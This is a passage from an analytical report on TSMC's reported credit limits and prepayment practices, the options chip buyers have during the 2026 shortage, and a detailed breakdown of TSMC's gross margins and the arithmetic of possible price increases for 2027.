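That stronger claim appeared in November, and the published versions seem to come from one newspaper. On 16 November two Chinese outlets relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that relied on unnamed insiders. Cailian's *AI循环融资疑虑升温* (2026) reported that TSMC bases each customer's credit limit on that customer's balance sheet, and also considers past loss rates, competitiveness and business outlook. It said TSMC demands cash above the limit and requires some customers to pay in advance to hold capacity. STAR Market Daily's *什么信号？台积电调整产能分配机制* (2026) gave the same details and presented the customer's finances as a basis for allocating capacity.

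English-language outlets later cited the Chinese site Kuai Keji, which gave its source only as people in the industry. This made the story appear to have a second origin. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) credited Kuai Keji with reporting it first, but dated that report to 18 to 20 November, after the Commercial Times story. It also noted that TSMC had neither confirmed the limits nor announced a new policy.

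Part of the system may be routine. International accounting rules already require companies to estimate the losses they expect on unpaid bills, and many suppliers set credit limits. Customers were also prepaying months before the story appeared. TSMC held NT$234 billion (about $7.3 billion) of their advance payments at the end of June, according to STAR Market Daily. That is less than a fifth of a quarter's revenue, so most of TSMC's business evidently did not depend on prepayment.

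| Allocation rule | Source | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC checks that data centres are ready for its chips | Wei, July and October | On the record |
| TSMC and its customers divide wafers between processor types | Wei, July | On the record |
| TSMC considers finances when it plans total capacity | TSMC, October | On the record |
| Some customers pay in advance to hold capacity | Commercial Times, unnamed insiders | Plausible, and consistent with the advance payments TSMC held |
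| Orders above a credit limit require cash | Commercial Times, unnamed insiders | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| A customer's finances help decide its share of wafers | Press accounts of the same report | Weakest, and TSMC has not said it |

Some buyers cannot secure AI chips from TSMC by paying more or paying in advance. New US rules took effect on 19 November, and *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites sources saying that TSMC was halting some Chinese AI chip orders at 16nm and below unless the customer obtained a US export licence. Without a licence, Chinese designers would mostly be limited to 28nm and 40nm, and could not use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the rules where they applied.

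### Ordering early

A designer that commits to its full volume early avoids the reported 10–15% premium on extra HPC wafers and gets its request in before a year when TSMC expects supply to be even tighter. But it risks ordering too much, and it cannot count on selling wafers it does not need. STAR Market Daily reported that, in principle, TSMC does not let customers sublet or auction their capacity, although a few can cooperate by licensing their photomasks, the stencils for printing a chip's layers.

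Avoiding the late-order premium is a weak reason on its own to order more wafers. At the top reported rates, for a wafer that cost 100 in 2026, committing early saves the designer 16.5 if it needs the wafer and wastes 110 if it doesn't. On price alone, committing is therefore worthwhile only if the designer is at least 87% sure it will need the wafer. That threshold no longer applies if late wafers are unavailable, because a designer that ordered too few then loses the profit on the finished chips.

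A large cloud company is in the best position to order early because it usually knows its building plans years ahead, can often use the chips in another project if one slips, and can show TSMC a site with power and racks. A start-up has less to show and must compete with much bigger customers. Nvidia and Apple take up a large part of TSMC's capacity, according to a foreign report relayed by Liberty Times in September, though TSMC was also supplying smaller companies such as the AI chip designer Cerebras. An early order won't help a start-up much if TSMC doubts its forecast. A signed contract from a cloud company with a data centre under construction would probably help more.

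### Paying in advance

Prepayment may secure wafers, and it lets a customer with a weak balance sheet show that its order is serious. TSMC is unlikely to go bankrupt while holding the money. The main risks are that the customer's design is late or that the market changes after the customer has paid.

The cost of paying a year early depends on the buyer's cost of capital. For a cloud company that borrows at 5%, it is about the same as a 5% price increase. For a start-up whose investors expect a return of 20% a year, it is about the same as a 20% increase, well above the base increase reported for 2027. TSMC will not lend buyers the money. Wei said in July that TSMC, unlike some chip designers, did not finance or invest in its customers or their customers, according to LSEG.

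At the B200's estimated costs, a small order of 10,000 accelerators needs about $9 million of processor dies, $11 million of packaging and $29 million of memory. A start-up that could afford to design such a chip could probably afford the dies too.

Cash is a bigger obstacle for companies that design custom chips for others and sell them in large volumes. They must pay TSMC when the wafers leave the line, STAR Market Daily reported, but their own customers pay only after packaging and final delivery. The more they sell, the more cash they need to cover the gap. MediaTek, GUC and Alchip were raising money through convertible bonds, new shares or bank loans. A large cloud company can borrow more cheaply, so it could take on part of the payment to secure its own chips, but it would bear some of the loss if the project failed.

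Smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing have less room to do this. According to brokers' figures in the same article, four such listed companies had net debt of about 7.5 times their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, compared with about 0.1 times for six large technology companies. People in the supply chain expected large AI projects to get advanced wafers first. If they are right, a small cloud company may do better buying standard accelerators than paying for its own chip.

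### Using an older node

A buyer could not have avoided the 2026 shortage by moving back one generation, though an older node offers cheaper wafers and a process whose faults TSMC already understands. Brown (2026), in *TSMC Supply Tighter than Demand at the Leading Edge*, reported in May that both 3nm and 4nm were fully loaded and that advanced packaging was constrained. TSMC is also converting 5nm equipment to 3nm, which reduces its older capacity.

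Chips made on an older node also use more electricity. TSMC says that its A14 process will use 25% to 30% less power than 2nm at the same speed, so a chip that stays on 2nm would need about 33% to 43% more power to do the same work. For a cloud company whose site has a fixed power supply, this costs far more than the cheaper wafer saves. An older node makes more sense for a start-up whose chip gets its advantage from an unusual design or does a narrow job, particularly if the chip needs no advanced packaging.

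### Using another packager or foundry

Changing packager is easier than changing foundry, because the designer can keep buying its wafers from TSMC. Wei has welcomed the idea, which directly addresses one of the tightest constraints. But 张 reported that Wei said in October he believed no other company had yet mass-produced packages as large as TSMC's biggest. TSMC may therefore be the only option for packaging the largest accelerators.

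Failed packages are the main cost of using a less experienced packager. A B200 package contains about $3,800 of dies and memory that a manufacturer cannot recover if the package fails. If the share of packages that work fell from 90% to 80%, the cost of lost parts would rise by about $530 for each good accelerator. That is almost six times the effect of a 10% increase in wafer prices, but still small compared with the loss from having no accelerator to sell. TSMC might help a customer whose outside packager ran into trouble. Analysts asked Wei about this in July and October, and both times he said supporting customers was the priority but did not promise capacity.

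A second foundry protects a designer against TSMC's prices, its allocation decisions and the risk of relying so heavily on Taiwan. But it requires a second design effort that takes years, so it cannot relieve a shortage in 2027. A large cloud company can afford to try another foundry with one chip while keeping the rest at TSMC. A start-up can rarely pay for two versions, but if it has not yet designed its first chip, it can choose Samsung or Intel without redoing any work. Either may give a small customer more attention than TSMC would, though poor yields or a late process could ruin a company with only one product.

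### Buying finished servers

A company that buys finished servers does not deal with TSMC and cannot choose the node or the packager. It can order early, prepay the server maker or accept an earlier generation of accelerator. Ordering early improves its chance of delivery but risks leaving it with outdated machines when a newer generation arrives. Prepaying the server maker protects it less than paying TSMC protects a chip designer, because the server maker may itself be waiting for chips. The contract should therefore state a delivery date and allow a refund if the server maker misses it.

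An older accelerator is worth considering if it is in stock and runs the buyer's software well, though it will use more electricity for the same work. Switching to another brand usually still means waiting for TSMC wafers, and may also require software changes. Renting computing power avoids tying up capital and can start sooner, but the buyer depends on the cloud company's prices and, if that company is heavily indebted, on its finances.

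Server buyers can also use the pass-through formula to check a seller's explanation for a price increase. If a seller raises the price of a $35,000 accelerator by 5%, or $1,750, and blames TSMC, a 10% increase in TSMC's wafer and packaging prices would account for about $200 of that. The buyer should ask how much of the rest is memory cost and how much is margin.

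## What the pricing policy means for TSMC's margins

A 10% increase in wafer prices would add only about 0.3% to the price of an AI accelerator. But TSMC's revenue was $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so charging 10% more for everything it sold would have brought in about $4.7 billion more, nearly all of it profit. Even without such an increase, its gross margin was almost seven percentage points higher than a year earlier, which its executives attributed to full factories and lower costs rather than higher prices.

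### Margins from quarter to quarter

TSMC's margin was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. It then rose for three quarters, until the start of large-scale 2nm production lowered it slightly.

| Quarter | Gross margin | Main reasons TSMC gave for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 59.5% | – |
| Q4 2025 | 62.3% | Cost savings, a favourable exchange rate, fuller factories |
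| Q1 2026 | 66.2% | Cost savings and fuller factories (given in January for the expected rise) |
| Q2 2026 | 67.7% | Cost savings and slightly fuller factories |
| Q3 2026 | 66.4% | Dilution from 2nm |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 65–67% | Further dilution from 2nm and overseas factories |

TSMC forecast a margin of 59% to 61% for the last quarter of 2025 and 63% to 65% for the first quarter of 2026. It beat the top of both ranges by more than a percentage point. The third-quarter margin was within its forecast range, so the forecast for the end of the year may be less cautious than the earlier ones.

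TSMC reported a 67.7% margin on the same day in July that Wei joked about 68%. A price increase of less than 1% would have raised it to 68%.

Gross profit rose from about $27 billion in the second quarter to $31 billion in the third even though gross margin fell, because sales grew much faster than the margin shrank. Operating margin, which also deducts research and overheads, was 58.7%, above the top of TSMC's forecast, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明*.

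### The six factors

TSMC says six factors determine its profitability. Huang referred to them in January and July 2026 without listing them, but the company named them on earlier results calls.

| Factor | Effect on gross margin in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developing and starting up new technology | Lowered it by 3–4 points in the second half, because of 2nm |
| Capacity utilisation (how full the factories are) | Raised it |
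| Cost reduction | Raised it, though overseas factories took back about 2 points |
| Technology mix | Less of a drag, as 3nm approached the company's average margin |
| Exchange rate | Raised it compared with 2025 |
| Pricing | No figure from TSMC |

Full factories help margins because most of a fab's costs are fixed. In January, Huang expected depreciation, the yearly charge for buildings and machines already bought, to grow by a high-teens percentage in 2026. By October, revenue was on course to grow by 44% for the year. Unless depreciation has greatly exceeded his forecast, its share of revenue is almost a fifth smaller than in 2025.

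A new node has the opposite effect, because TSMC starts to depreciate the machines while the lines are partly empty and an unusually large share of the chips are faulty. In July Huang expected 2nm to lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year, according to LSEG's transcript. The node provided only 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter. For 2nm to lower the average that much, its margin must have been roughly 20% to 32%, compared with about 70% for the rest of the business.

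Margins on new nodes recover over time. Huang said in January that 3nm, which entered volume production at the end of 2022, would reach the company's average margin during 2026. In October 2025, he said 2nm was more profitable than 3nm had been at the same stage, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網.

The overseas factories reduce the margin for longer. In January and July, Huang forecast that they would lower it by 2 to 3 points in the early stages of the expansion and 3 to 4 points later. In October he cut the 2026 figure to nearly 2 points because of TSMC's larger scale and cost savings. He still expected a reduction of 3 to 4 points over the next few years as more American fabs start up, according to 张.

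TSMC's margin also depends on the exchange rate, which it cannot control and which moved strongly in its favour. TSMC charges mostly in US dollars but records most of its costs in Taiwan dollars, so a weaker Taiwan dollar raises its margin. According to StatementDog's account of the October 2025 call, each 1% move in the exchange rate changes the margin by about 0.4 percentage points. That is consistent with TSMC's costs at the time, which were 40.5% of revenue, because 1% of 40.5 is about 0.4. At a margin of 66.4%, the effect would be slightly smaller.

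Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reported that third-quarter revenue grew by 50.9% in Taiwan dollars but by 41.2% in US dollars. A US dollar was therefore worth about 7% more in Taiwan dollars than a year earlier, which would have added roughly two and a half percentage points to TSMC's margin. TSMC could lose those points if the exchange rate reversed, even if its prices, customers and factories stayed the same.

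More expensive equipment affects margins more slowly, because its cost is spread over several years as depreciation. If TSMC spread each year's capital spending evenly over five years, the 2025 budget would cost about $8 billion a year and the 2026 budget about $12 billion. The extra $4 billion is a little over 2% of TSMC's expected 2026 revenue. This will have little effect on margins while sales are growing by 40%, but TSMC will have to bear the same charge if sales stop growing.

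### How much of the rise came from prices

TSMC lists pricing among the factors that affect its margins, but Huang did not mention it when he explained the margins for the last quarter of 2025 or for the second and third quarters of 2026. In his outlook for 2026, he said "we continue to work hard to earn our value", according to TSMC's January transcript. The company also uses that phrase when it discusses pricing, so he probably meant prices, but he gave no figure.

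Huang's July outlook is more ambiguous. He said very strong demand for advanced chips would partly offset the margin dilution from 2nm, but he did not say whether this would come from fuller factories, a shift in sales towards more profitable products or higher prices.

Powerchip (PSMC), a smaller Taiwanese foundry, was much more direct about the effect of prices. Its gross margin reached 48% in the third quarter, and 三立新聞網's *力積電毛利率衝48％ Q4營收估雙位數成長、明年成熟製程再漲價* lists price increases first among the reasons, ahead of fuller factories and the halting of lines at its Tongluo plant. Its president, 朱憲國, said that recent increases were not yet fully reflected in revenue and that the company aimed to raise mature-node prices by another 10% to 20% in 2027. TSMC could have given its investors a similar explanation if prices had been the main cause of its own margin increase.

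A rough estimate supports TSMC's version. The January 2026 price increase covered 5nm and newer nodes, according to TrendForce, and those nodes made up 63% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025. If their prices rose by 3% to 5%, as the Taiwanese press reported, TSMC's average price rose by 2% to 3%. That would have added about one percentage point to a margin of 59.5%. Even with a 10% rise on 3nm, the effect would have been less than two percentage points.

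The margin rose by 6.9 points over the year, even though 2nm chips lowered it by 3 to 4 points. If the currency added 2.5 points and prices added 1, then fuller factories, cost savings and a better mix of products must have added about 7.

### The arithmetic of a price increase

The effect of any future increase follows from the definition of gross margin:

*Gross margin = 1 − cost ÷ price*

At a margin of 66.4%, a wafer that sells for 100 costs 33.6 to make. If TSMC raises the price to 105 and nothing else changes, the margin becomes 1 − 33.6 ÷ 105, or 68.0%. A price of 110 gives about 69.5%. Each additional increase of 5 raises the margin by slightly less than the one before.

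To reach the memory makers' 86% margin, TSMC would have to charge 2.4 times as much. Quadrupling its prices, which Wei ruled out, would raise its margin to 91.6%.

But costs are unlikely to stay fixed. The next table starts from the same 66.4% and also includes increases in the cost of making each wafer, with volume unchanged.

| | Cost unchanged | Cost up 5% | Cost up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price unchanged** | 66.4% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
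| **Price up 5%** | 68.0% | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| **Price up 10%** | 69.5% | 67.9% | 66.4% |

If TSMC's prices and costs rise by the same percentage, its gross margin stays the same but its gross profit per wafer grows. If both rise by 5%, gross profit on the wafer goes from 66.4 to 69.7.

This matters when TSMC or its suppliers say that higher costs explain higher prices. A 5% rise in costs adds 1.7 to the cost of the wafer, so a 1.7% price increase would recover all of it. TSMC's margin would slip to 65.3%, but its profit per wafer would stay the same. If price increases should only recover added costs, costs alone justify a 5% increase only when each wafer costs 15% more to make, and a 10% increase only when it costs 30% more. The reported increases for 2027 look like compensation for costs if TSMC is entitled to keep its percentage margin, but much less so if it is entitled only to recover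 the added costs.

### What the October call implied for 2027

Huang gave no margin forecast for 2027 in his prepared remarks in October. He described the pressure on margins from overseas factories and the cost savings that would offset part of it. 张 reported that TSMC thought it too early to give a figure for capital spending after 2026. Wei said the company was planning cautiously for 2027 because higher component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer markets.

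Wei was more positive about prices, but just as vague. He expected the value of semiconductors in the global supply chain to keep rising, giving TSMC and its customers more opportunities to capture it. As investors asked about the reported price increases, he called TSMC's wafer pricing flexible, 三立新聞網 reported. If that flexibility includes charging more for wafers from Arizona, it would directly reduce the margin dilution from overseas factories.

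The reported increases for 2027 can be set against the dilution Huang described. If overseas factories take 3 to 4 points off the margin instead of about 2, TSMC loses another 1 to 2 points. Starting from the third quarter's 66.4% and leaving other costs unchanged, the outcomes are roughly these:

| Average price increase in 2027 | Margin before extra overseas dilution | Margin after it |
|---|---|---|
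| 3% (the low end of DIGITIMES' range) | 67.4% | 65.4–66.4% |
| 5% (the low end of Nikkei's range) | 68.0% | 66.0–67.0% |
| 10% (the high end of Nikkei's range) | 69.5% | 67.5–68.5% |

At the lower end, the increase would do little more than hold the margin steady. At the upper end, TSMC would gain one or two points. The table may somewhat overstate the extra dilution in 2027, because the second Arizona fab is not due to start volume production until the third quarter. After the call, foreign brokers' estimates differed on both TSMC's 2027 growth and the overseas dilution, according to 三立新聞網's *外資預估分歧！台積電法說後 「8大廠」法人最新評等*.

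The table leaves out 2nm, which could keep lowering the average margin even as it becomes more profitable. If 2nm grew from 8% to 20% of sales and its margin improved to 50%, while the rest of the business earned 70%, the overall margin would still be 4 points lower than it would be without 2nm. TSMC would also lose about one point of margin if the Taiwan dollar strengthened by 3%.

### Profit given up, or orders kept

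Estimates of what stable prices cost TSMC depend on how much it might otherwise have raised them. The figures below assume that higher prices would have taken effect in July 2026 and that TSMC would have sold just as many wafers. The fourth-quarter figures use the midpoint of TSMC's revenue forecast, $53.3 billion, and assume that 3nm accounted for the same share of sales as in the third quarter.

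| Possible increase | Extra revenue, Q3 | Extra revenue, Q4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% on 3nm only | $2.3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 5% on everything | $2.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 10% on everything | $4.7 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 2.4 times the price, for an 86% margin | $65 billion | $75 billion |

The last row is a theoretical limit that TSMC could not realistically have chosen, because many makers of cheaper chips would have stopped ordering. The first row is the increase that the Taiwanese press reported in May and that TrendForce said TSMC had postponed. If the increase was a firm plan, postponing it cost TSMC up to $5 billion over the half-year.

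Shareholders' strongest argument against restraint is in the middle of the table. At the tax rate of 17% to 18% that Huang forecast for 2026, a 10% price increase would have added about $3.9 billion, or 16%, to third-quarter net profit of roughly $24 billion. TSMC would have had to lose around a tenth of its volume to cancel out the gain, which was unlikely with customers queuing for wafers. But TSMC usually settles prices a year ahead, so to earn the extra profit in 2026 it would have had to reopen many of those agreements. That would have been very close to the sudden increase that Wei said TSMC does not make.

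TSMC's cash flow already covered its capital spending and dividends, so most of any extra profit would probably have gone into savings or to shareholders. Its return on equity, the profit it earns on shareholders' money, was 45.5% in the third quarter, compared with a long-term target in the high twenties.

The argument for keeping prices stable is that customers will give TSMC more business when chips are plentiful than they otherwise would. Suppose two-thirds of TSMC's production costs are fixed. On sales of 100, losing a tenth of its volume would reduce gross profit by about 9, while a 10% price increase would raise it by 10. Forgoing that increase throughout a shortage would therefore make up for the lost profit only if it saved about 11% of TSMC's volume in a slump of the same length and size.

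Goodwill is unlikely to save that many orders. A designer whose chips are not selling will cut its orders however fairly TSMC treated it in 2026. Loyalty would matter mainly when the designer chooses a foundry for a later node.

In a slump, customers' goodwill could help TSMC's prices more than its sales volume. If customers accept that TSMC will not cut prices by 10% because it earlier passed up a 10% increase, the exchange is roughly even on each wafer sold. There is no evidence yet that customers will accept this, and a buyer that paid the reported premium for late orders may not.

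TSMC has room for its margins to fall. On the same assumption about fixed costs, a slump in which it sold 20% fewer wafers at 10% lower prices would reduce its gross margin from 66.4% to 56.4%, still just above its long-term target of 56%.
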